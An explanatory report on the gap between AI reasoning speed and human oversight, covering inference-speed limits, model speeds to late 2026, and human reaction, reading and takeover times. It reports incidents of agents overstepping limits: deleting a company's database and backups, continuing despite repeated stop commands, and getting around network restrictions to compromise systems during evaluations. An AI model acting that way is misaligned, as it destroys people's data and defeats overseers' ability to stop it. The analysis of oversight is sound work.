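# Thinking-speed gaps between AI systems and the humans overseeing them

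## What is a thinking-speed gap, and why does it matter for oversight?

A thinking-speed gap is the ratio between the pace at which an AI system reasons or acts and the pace at which the person overseeing it can follow. If a system writes twenty words in the time its overseer needs to read one, the gap is twenty. The gap matters because many plans for keeping AI systems safe give a person the power to step in, which helps only while there is still harm left to prevent. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised this concern in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed an adapted version the following May.

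In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may lose control of a machine that works faster than they can understand it. He was disputing the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because nothing comes out of it except what they put in. Wiener accepted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But machines already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so a machine no cleverer than its owner could finish a job long before the owner understood how the machine was doing it, and criticism would then come too late to matter. He concluded that human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance. Otherwise, the "very slowness of our human actions" may remove control altogether, as when a driver reacts to a wall after the car has hit it.

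To turn a machine off in time, a person needs a working switch and has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the overseer of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they get no feedback about where their limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow by a driver's standards, but the bottles pile up faster than the owner learns about them.

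Wiener thought learning machines made matters worse. Checkers programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and the people who built such machines no longer followed many of the steps behind the machines' moves. He concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast and irreversible to interrupt should be quite sure that the purpose built into it is the one they want.

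Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* records his core argument that a machine has no will, and that any "intentions" it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel may have been right, but the point about timing still holds, because the bottle factory bankrupts its owner even though it has no will and carries out its instructions exactly.

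### How an AI system spends its time

Today these systems are mostly built on language models, which read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A model normally writes its tokens in sequence, and each depends on the ones before it, so running more copies of the model does not speed up a single chain of reasoning. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one copy, or instance, produces in a single chain of reasoning. Throughput is the total output of many instances running in parallel. An operator who goes from one instance to a hundred can multiply throughput by a hundred without changing serial speed.

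High serial speed and large numbers of parallel instances strain an overseer in different ways. If an instance produces 100 tokens per second, it writes about 75 words per second, while a person might read five, so the gap is a factor of 15. With a hundred such instances and one reader, the gap is a factor of 1,500, although no single chain of reasoning has sped up. The added instances reduce coverage, the share of the system's actions that a person reviews. More reviewers can restore coverage, but they help far less with high serial speed, because ten people cannot understand one argument ten times faster than one person can.

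An AI agent can take actions, such as deleting a file, that a model that only writes text cannot. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside software that runs a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. In each step, the model reads its instructions and the results so far, then reasons in tokens about what to do next. The surrounding software, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's output into an action, such as running a command, and feeds the result back to the model as text. A developer can also add a checkpoint to the harness that holds an action until someone approves it.

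The length of a step is therefore the reading time, plus the number of reasoning tokens divided by the serial speed, plus the action time. An agent that reasons for 400 tokens at 100 tokens per second spends four seconds reasoning, and reading and running a command might add another second, for a total of five. The time per step doesn't determine how quickly an agent can do damage, because one command can erase one file or an entire disk.

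### Noticing, deciding, stopping

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. According to the paper, intervening requires both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. To analyze timing, it helps to split oversight into three steps: noticing that something is wrong, deciding what to do, and stopping it. The overseer then has to check that the stop worked, so the steps form a loop. The oversight delay is the time from the start of a harmful action to its effective stop. If the harm is complete before then, the intervention comes too late to prevent it.

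*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes this deadline in its definition of control, which covers only action taken "while intervention can still alter the outcome". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets similar conditions, requiring that reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. Without these, approval is largely a formality.

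In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, and then the backups. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent was on a routine task and did not ask for confirmation. According to *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing. Nine seconds gave him little time to work out what was happening, let alone choose a response.

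In the other case, the overseer noticed and decided quickly enough, and nearly all the delay that mattered was in stopping the agent. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but in February she watched it rapidly delete emails from her inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes Yue's post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds that the agent kept going despite repeated commands to stop, until Yue shut it down at the computer hosting it.

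Humans also have to be monitoring an AI system to notice a problem. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an industry survey in which organisations reported 82 percent confidence in governing their AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1 percent of their deployed agents.

The effect of a slow overseer depends on whether the person is in the loop or on the loop. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it, so a slow person delays the work. For example, an email assistant drafts a reply but doesn't send it until its owner presses "send". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene, like a driver whose car steers itself along the motorway. A driver who reacts too slowly won't prevent an accident.

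Yue had asked for the safer arrangement but ended up with the riskier one because, by her account, the agent's software lost her instruction to ask first when it compressed earlier text to make room for more. Approval can fail even when the agent does ask, because a person facing a long queue of requests may approve them without enough context to judge any of them.

The European Union's AI Act relies on the stopping part of the loop. It requires providers of high-risk systems to let overseers bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a "stop" button or similar procedure, although the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call it naive to assume, as the Act does, that a person can make sense of an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its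 actions is technically possible. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone specified those events in advance, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. They say only that these tools "might not" work for agents, and reversal did eventually work in the PocketOS case. Crane confirmed two days after the deletion that the company had its data back, though its customers had by then been through an outage of more than 30 hours.

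### Reaction, review and deliberation

People work on at least three time scales. Reaction, such as a driver braking when a brake light comes on ahead, takes under a second because the signal is simple and the driver already knows the right response. Review, which means understanding an action well enough to judge it, takes seconds to hours. Deliberation by an institution takes days to months because people have to collect evidence, consult one another and agree on who may decide.

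Comparisons between human and machine speed commonly use reaction time, so they cover only the first of these. By that measure, the agent that takes five seconds per action looks slow, since a person who reacts in a quarter of a second is twenty times faster. But if judging one action properly takes two minutes, the agent takes about 24 more actions before the reviewer reaches a verdict on the first. After an hour, the agent has taken 720 actions and the reviewer has judged 30, about 4 percent, and the backlog is still growing. Reid and colleagues discuss oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the failures of systems of several agents. In this example, oversight saturates with only one agent, working at an ordinary speed.

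Real incidents fall into the same range. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is hundreds of reaction times, long enough for an operator to press a key if they already know they need to. *Governing at Machine Speed* describes an intruder who moved from one machine to others in the same network in 27 seconds, and calls it an "architectural impossibility" for a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act in that time. The figure comes from CrowdStrike, which sells defences against such intrusions, so it does not represent a neutral sample of attacks. "Impossibility" is also a little strong, since an operator with a clear alarm and authority to cut the connection could act in 27 seconds, though they would not have time to evaluate and escalate first.

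At the institutional scale, a thinking-speed gap can matter even when the machine is not fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a brief by a United Nations scientific panel, report that between May and July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Faster reflexes would not have helped them, because, as in the bottle factory, the crucial information arrived too late, in this case by about two months. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped the message board through which they communicated, but within days of the evaluations restarting the agents had built a new one.

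Some oversight is slow by design and still useful. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers retrain or redesign a system, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Longer-term oversight often uses data gathered over days or weeks, and it prevents later harms. This is valuable when harms are small and recurring, as when a model's accuracy drifts, but it doesn't help when the first harm is irreversible.

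People will not react much faster than they do now, but they can stop more harms in time by making some decisions earlier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes this for security responses that cannot wait for approval, such as taking a computer off the network when it is leaking data. An accountable person defines beforehand which actions the machine may take at speed, and allows only those that the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. All other actions wait for approval or stay out of the machine's reach. This is close to Wiener's advice to settle the purpose before starting a machine that nobody can interrupt. With these limits in place, the overseer does not have to keep up with the machine, provided that whoever set them judged correctly which actions can be undone.

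## How fast do AI systems think, and what limits their speed?

In late 2026, leading language models write about 50 tokens per second on standard service and several hundred on the fastest paid tiers. The standard speed seems to have hardly changed since 2023, although chips have improved a great deal. This is partly because of how models produce tokens and partly because of how much providers are willing to spend on speed.

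### Why a model writes one token at a time

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed after training. To produce a token, chips run the text so far through the weights layer by layer, which is called a forward pass, and compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts another pass. Each pass must wait for the previous one because its input includes the token just picked. Reading a prompt takes much less time per token because the whole prompt already exists, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel.

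Arithmetic usually isn't what holds up the writing. A chip can keep only a little data right beside its arithmetic units, so it fetches the weights from separate memory, and it has to fetch them again for every new token. This puts a floor under the time per token:

time per token ≥ (bytes of active weights ÷ memory bandwidth) + communication delay

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the memory can deliver. The communication delay is the time chips spend exchanging partial results when a model is spread over several of them. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks, or experts, so only the active weights, the ones the token uses, count.

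A model with 100 GB of active weights running on eight of Nvidia's GB200 chips can write at most about 640 tokens per second, not counting the time the chips spend communicating with each other. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the combined bandwidth of a 72-chip rack at 576 TB per second, or 8 TB per second per chip. Eight chips can therefore read 64 TB per second, and reading the 100 GB of weights for each token takes 1.6 milliseconds.

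Real systems fall well short of this. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight Chinese model. In the best fit, the chips reached 30 percent of their rated bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds on every pass. Together, these corrections raise the 1.6 milliseconds in the example to about 10 and cut the speed from 640 tokens per second to a little under 100.

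### What speed costs

An operator can cut the time it takes to read a model's weights by spreading them over more chips, since each chip then reads a smaller share. Earlier theoretical work suggested that this could continue indefinitely, with serial speed quadrupling each time the cost per token doubled. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) asked why, if so, nobody was selling much faster models.

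Erdil's model has four constraints: how fast the chips do arithmetic, how fast they read memory, how much data the network between them can carry, and latency, the fixed delay in every exchange between chips, even for the shortest message. For a given language model and type of chip, Erdil's model searches over the number of chips, the ways of dividing the work among them, and the number of requests they process together. It then plots the highest serial speed available at each cost per token.

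A simplified version, which leaves out the network's carrying capacity and assumes that arithmetic is not the bottleneck, already contains the main idea:

time per token = 2 × L × r × t × (√N − 1) + W ÷ (N × B)

Here L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer (usually four), t the delay of one hop between chips (about a microsecond), N the number of chips, W the size of the weights in bytes and B the bandwidth of one chip. The first term is the communication time, which grows with N because the chips have to add up their partial results in each exchange, and more chips mean more hops. The second term is the time spent reading the weights, which shrinks as N grows.

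Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers and 140 GB of weights. Nvidia's H100 chips read 3.3 TB per second, so a single chip, if it could hold the model, would need 42 milliseconds per token to read the weights. Splitting the model across 26 chips cuts the reading time to 1.6 milliseconds but adds 2.6 milliseconds of communication, which gives about 234 tokens per second, the maximum for this setup. With 100 chips, reading takes only 0.4 milliseconds but communication takes 5.8, and the speed drops to about 160 tokens per second.

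The formula also implies that, for models of the usual shape, speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. This closely fits the measurements Erdil cites for Google's PaLM models, which took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Doubling memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by 20 percent or less while the text is short, because latency is the larger problem. In Erdil's model, serial speed at a fixed cost per token rose by only about 25 percent per generation over three generations of Nvidia chips.

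Long texts also slow generation, because for each new token the chips must read the KV cache, a stored record of the earlier text, as well as the weights. The cache grows with the text, and each conversation needs its own. For Mistral Large 2, which has 244 GB of weights, Erdil calculates that a text of 100,000 tokens adds 36 GB of reading per token. When more than seven such conversations share the chips, reading their caches takes longer than reading the weights. This particularly affects agents, because their instructions, results and earlier reasoning pile up over a long task.

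Providers mostly don't sell the maximum speed. In the full version of Erdil's model, with chips at $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B can run at up to 122 tokens per second. With the setup that best matches what customers seem willing to pay for, it runs at 61 tokens per second and costs $1.31 per million tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, the two speeds are 215 and 116. If Erdil is right, providers choose for commercial reasons to run models at roughly half the speed the same hardware could reach. Overseers who plan around today's ordinary speed are therefore relying on prices that can change quickly.

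Erdil's ceilings hold for H100 chips with Nvidia's standard communication software. Newer hardware and different ways of generating text have since passed them.

### Moving the trade-off

Batching, the most common technique, makes tokens cheaper but does not raise serial speed. The chips read the weights once and use them for every request in the batch, which spreads the expense over many customers. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for a rack of 72 chips, adding users raises throughput until about 870 share the rack. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and each extra user slows the others. Batching also removes much of the advantage of a mixture of experts, because different requests need different experts. If each token uses one expert in ten at random, Erdil's formula implies that the chips read 88 percent of the experts for a batch of only 20 requests. A provider who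 wants high serial speed therefore runs small batches and charges each customer more.

Speculative decoding speeds up a single chain of reasoning. A small, fast draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. It can check them in parallel because they already exist, like the tokens in a prompt. The software keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check, replaces that one and continues from there. The check compares the probabilities that the two models gave each token, using a rule that keeps the output statistically identical to what the large model would have written alone.

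The gain from speculative decoding depends on how often the large model accepts the draft model's tokens. If it accepts each token with probability a, and the draft is k tokens long, Erdil gives the average yield per pass of the large model as (1 − aᵏ) ÷ (1 − a). With five-token drafts and a at 0.8, the middle of the range Erdil measured, the yield is about 3.4 tokens. Running the draft model and checking several tokens at once offset some of this gain. In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding speeds up Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and raises the cost per token by about 12 percent.

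Hardware makers have tried to reduce the time spent reading weights by putting the memory on the chip. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes how Cerebras keeps a model's weights in 44 GB of memory on a chip the size of a silicon wafer. Cerebras splits the layers of larger models across several wafers in sequence, so a model with 500 GB of weights would need at least twelve. Faster memory doesn't remove the communication delay, though. Erdil notes that Groq's chips have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but that Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the quickest provider on Nvidia hardware.

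Diffusion models generate many tokens at once instead of one after another. Simon Willison, a software developer who has tracked fast models on his blog since 2024, quotes a reader's explanation of how they work. The model starts with a blank passage and predicts every word at once. The software keeps perhaps a tenth of the predictions, and the model predicts the rest again with those words in place. The passage is complete after ten rounds, which must run in sequence, while an ordinary model would need one pass for each token.

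In May 2025 Willison measured Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens per second. Google compared its quality with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the company's cheapest models, so this fast model was also fairly weak. If diffusion models catch up in quality, they will create a small new problem for oversight, because nobody can read along with a text whose words appear in random order.

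### Speeds and prices since 2023

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the standard-service speed of one leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from the AI request-routing company Vercel, gives the standard-service speed of another, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For the fastest tiers, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, 14 times its Standard speed. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports up to 8 times Standard speed for the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra.

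| Date | Model and service | Tokens per second | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | GPT-4, reported design, on H100 chips | 56 at most | Calculated ceiling without speculative decoding, Erdil |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 70B, tool-use version, on Groq | 330 | Willison |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B on Cerebras | 2,000 | Willison |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large 2 on Cerebras | over 1,100 | Company figure, Willison |
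| August 2025 | Kimi K2, standard and turbo | 10 and 40 | Company figures, Willison |
| October 2025 | SWE-1.5, a coding model, on Cerebras | up to 950 | Company figure, Willison |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model | over 1,200 | Company figure, Willison |
| February 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas hardware | 17,000 | Willison |
| June 2026 | DiffusionGemma, a small diffusion model | at least 500 | Timed by Willison |
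| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | Implied by the Ultrafast figures, OpenAI |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | Company figure, OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard | 47 | Vercel |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to about 375 | Eight times the Standard speed above, Harris |

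The highest speed is for a very small model. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built hardware around that one model and compressed its weights to between three and six bits each. But the standard speeds for the best models of their day are all near 50 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists similar speeds. On a premium tier, enterprise customers are guaranteed more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, more than 50 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and more than 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

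Providers have probably used most of the hardware gains to run larger models and lower prices. They have also used them to produce more tokens in total. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce, for a model of fixed size, grows 3.4-fold each year. In ordinary service, the thinking-speed gap has therefore grown mainly because operators can run more instances.

Customers can now buy extra serial speed, and it has become much cheaper. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that offered 2.5 times the speed for up to six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By November, Anthropic was offering up to 2.5 times the speed on the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 for $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, twice the standard prices of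 $8 and $40 given in its *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also prices that model's Fast mode at twice the standard $10 and $50.

Ultrafast also spread quickly. In August only a select group of companies had it, but by 18 November OpenAI was opening it to $200 Pro subscribers for the new GPT-6.2 Sol, and to $500 subscribers for GPT-6.2 Astra as well (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). The October version for GPT-6 Astra ran on Nvidia's ordinary Blackwell chips, so a large speed-up no longer depends on specialised hardware. Harris, writing for Nvidia, quotes an OpenAI executive who credits the company's internal models with helping to optimise the software behind it.

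### Does token speed measure thinking speed?

A chip's clock speed does not show how fast an AI system thinks, Erdil argued in a 2024 blog post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He was responding to the argument, sometimes made, that AI systems must think millions of times faster than humans because a chip's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while a synapse in the brain fires at most about a hundred times. One tick is too short for any useful computation. On the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical large model has to do about 200 of these larger multiplications in sequence for each token, which takes 20 milliseconds and gives a speed of 50 tokens per second. Erdil remarked that this is not far from human reading speed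 and concluded that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they were far better at working in parallel.

The post's estimate of 50 tokens per second proved too low as a limit within the year, when Cerebras reached 2,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, a far more capable model, exceeds the estimate 15-fold. The estimate was too low because it used a figure of 100 microseconds, which assumed that the operator wants to use the chips efficiently. Replacing that with the post's own minimum of 4.5 microseconds gives about 1,100 tokens per second. However, 50 tokens per second is still a good description of what providers normally sell.

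In reply to the post, an engineer who works on AI chips wrote that hardware with a separate multiplier for every weight could run a model about a million times faster than a brain, though a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Erdil called this speculative and pointed out that signals would take too long to cross a single chip of that size. The engineer proposed using thousands of smaller chips instead, but conceded that nobody would build such a system, because slower hardware shared by many users earns more from the same amount of silicon.

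A second commenter accepted the figure of 50 tokens per second but drew the opposite conclusion. At that rate a model writes about 18,000 lines of code per hour, easily 100 times a programmer's output if quality is ignored. Erdil answered that the comparison can't ignore quality, since by that logic a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote tokens more slowly than the older GPT-3.5, yet it was fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a hard problem. Another participant suggested comparing times only on tasks that both a model and a person can complete, and judged language models to be 10 to 100 times faster by that test.

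That last proposal seems the most sensible measure of thinking speed. For oversight, however, quality matters less than Erdil's argument implies, because an overseer has to keep up with an agent's bad decisions as well as its good ones. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, and the deletion required no deep thought.

Token speed is a poor guide to that rate too, because models differ in how much they write before they act. A model that reasons for 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes ten seconds, and so does one that reasons for 7,500 tokens at 750 per second. Developers can choose how much a model reasons. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. Anthropic recommends combining fast mode with lower effort for simple tasks that must finish as soon as possible.

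A test by Cerebras found a larger gap between two models in writing speed than in the time they took to finish. By the company's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast writes tokens 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5. Er reports that it answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. The averages were 16 and 113 seconds per question, a ratio of seven. Either the faster model wrote more per question or it spent more of its time on something other than writing. Cerebras sells the faster hardware and ran the test itself, so the true ratio may be lower. In another of the company's tests, which used a single model, office tasks finished only 5.6 times as fast when tokens arrived up to 14 times as fast.

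Fewer tokens don't guarantee a quicker result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. According to Keverenge, some early testers found that the models got stuck in unproductive loops or gave up on tasks too soon, which wasted more time than the shorter outputs saved. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed substantial changes it made in the last days before the launch.

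The agent from the previous section generates 400 tokens of reasoning per action. At 750 tokens per second instead of 100, it would need about 1.5 seconds per action instead of five, and it would complete 78 actions instead of 24 while a reviewer judges the first. Its developer might instead use the extra speed to let it reason for 3,000 tokens before each action. Each action would then take five seconds again, but anyone checking the agent's reasoning would have to read about 2,250 words per action instead of 300.

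## How quickly can people notice, understand and intervene?

A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after an expected signal, but may need ten seconds or more to understand a traffic scene after looking away, and a minute to read 240 words.

### Reaction and choice

Simple reaction time is how long a person takes to give a known response to a signal they are waiting for. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured it in 1,469 adults in New Zealand. Participants clicked a gaming mouse as fast as they could whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen, at irregular intervals of 1 to 1.8 seconds. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the screen and the mouse. Detecting the bull's eye took about 131 milliseconds, and moving the finger took the rest. People aged 18 to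 24 were only 21 milliseconds faster than those aged 59 to 65.

The conditions were close to ideal, with one signal, one response, 20 practice rounds and a test of about four minutes. Even so, participants missed about 3 percent of the signals, and about 3 percent of their clicks came too early or too late to count.

Reaction takes longer when there is something to choose. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick had people watch between two and ten lamps, which lit up in random order, and press the key that matched each one. The time they needed grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. A year later Ray Hyman repeated the experiment and expressed the choices in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits. Hick's law is usually written as:

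reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

In this formula, n is the number of equally likely options, a is the reaction time when there is no choice to make, and b is the extra time per bit. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate in these experiments at about 5 bits per second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds. With a at 0.23 seconds, a person needs about 0.43 seconds to choose between two options and 0.83 seconds to choose among eight. Going from eight to sixteen adds only 0.2 seconds. Practice reduces b, and so does a natural match between signal and response, such as a key beneath each lamp.

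Suppose an operator can pause an agent, cut its network connection, revoke its passwords or restore a backup. Under Hick's law, choosing among the four takes about 0.63 seconds if each alarm points clearly to one of them and the operator has learned which. That estimate excludes the time it takes to work out what has gone wrong.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, collected measurements like Hick's from almost a century of research and concluded that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. For each task, they counted the possible outcomes that mattered, converted that number to bits and divided by the time taken.

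A very good typist writes 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on that predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. To check that finger speed was not the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the solver took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits per second. Another, who memorised ones and zeros for five minutes, reached only 5 bits per second.

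These are mostly experts' rates. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words per minute, or only about 4 bits per second by the same method.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the newspaper that the measure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover when they trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, quoted in Scientific American, also accepts the limit and doubts that neural engineering could get around it.

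The result also depends on what one counts. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites one estimate of 39 bits per second, based on sounds, and another of 13, based on words. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure includes only differences that change the outcome of the task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard they press it.

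This last point limits what we can learn about oversight from the figure. A decision to approve or reject an action carries at most one bit, however much reading and thinking went into it. A reviewer who takes two minutes per action therefore produces less than a hundredth of a bit per second, a thousand times below the supposed limit, but may still be working as fast as anyone could. People can carry out decisions at roughly ten bits per second in a task they have mastered, but we can't infer much from that rate about how long a good judgment takes.

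Zheng and Meister's other main observation, that people think about one thing at a time, applies better to oversight. Someone who faces two tasks at once has to delay the second, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. An overseer with ten agents on ten screens follows at most one at a time.

### Reading

Most of what a language model produces is text, so reading speed matters more to its overseer than reaction time. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. They read fiction slightly faster, at 260 words per minute, because its words are shorter. Older people and people reading in a second language are slower.

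The often-quoted figure of 300 words per minute is therefore too high for most people. Zheng and Meister's estimate for reading, 28 to 45 bits per second, also looks too high, because it implies 336 to 540 words per minute at one bit per character and five characters per word. By the same conversion, Brysbaert's average is about 20 bits per second, which is closer to Zheng and Meister's general figure of 10.

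Overseers can't close the gap by speed reading. Brysbaert cites a review by Keith Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. People can scan a text for a particular word much faster, but an overseer would have to know what to look for.

Some older reading tests in Brysbaert's review come closer to what an overseer does, because participants had to find a word that didn't belong. In one paragraph, someone goes out to buy shoes and comes home to find they have forgotten to go to the flower shop. Students read easy texts like this at about 309 words per minute. On a test with college-level paragraphs they read 212 words per minute, and on another test they read 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The harder tests also ran for longer, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop. But an agent's log of commands and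 code is harder to read than a story about shoes, so 238 words per minute probably overestimates how fast anyone could check one.

### Taking back control of a car

Some of the best measurements of people stepping in for a machine come from driving research. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may watch a video. When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a takeover request, usually with a sound, light or vibration, and the driver has a limited time to respond. Researchers mostly study these handovers in simulators.

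Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these transitions. They define takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10 percent. The mean was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 cases reported by car manufacturers and 2.72 seconds in 520 cases from the research literature, where averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The manufacturers' figure may be lower because their test drivers were already watching the road. In most studies some drivers took far longer than the average, so a car that allows only the mean time will not give them enough.

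People can take over the controls faster than they can understand the situation. UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* describes a simulator study of 60 people aged 20 to 76. After a highly distracting drive, 90 percent of them had looked back at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to also check the mirror and the speedometer, which the researchers took as a sign that they were aware of the traffic situation. Many drivers were therefore in control of the car for about five seconds before they knew what was around it.

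Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, and it takes longer to build the more it has to include. In an experiment reported in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reconstructed the positions of the cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were going relative to their own.

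The time people take to regain control also varies more than the time they take to react. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* divides each of 540 takeovers into two stages. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button, and none took longer than 5.55 seconds. They then took another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the vehicle, but this ranged from 0.05 seconds to more than 21.

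Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over from an automated system, although Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves them with low situation awareness. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a UK report, describes approval guidelines, and the first automated lane-keeping system approved under them requires the driver to take over within ten seconds. When Liang and colleagues compared the times researchers recommend with the times drivers took, they found that drivers took over after 2.65 seconds on average, which left them another 6 seconds of the recommended time to deal with the situation. Drivers given much more time than that may mistake the early request to take over for a false alarm.

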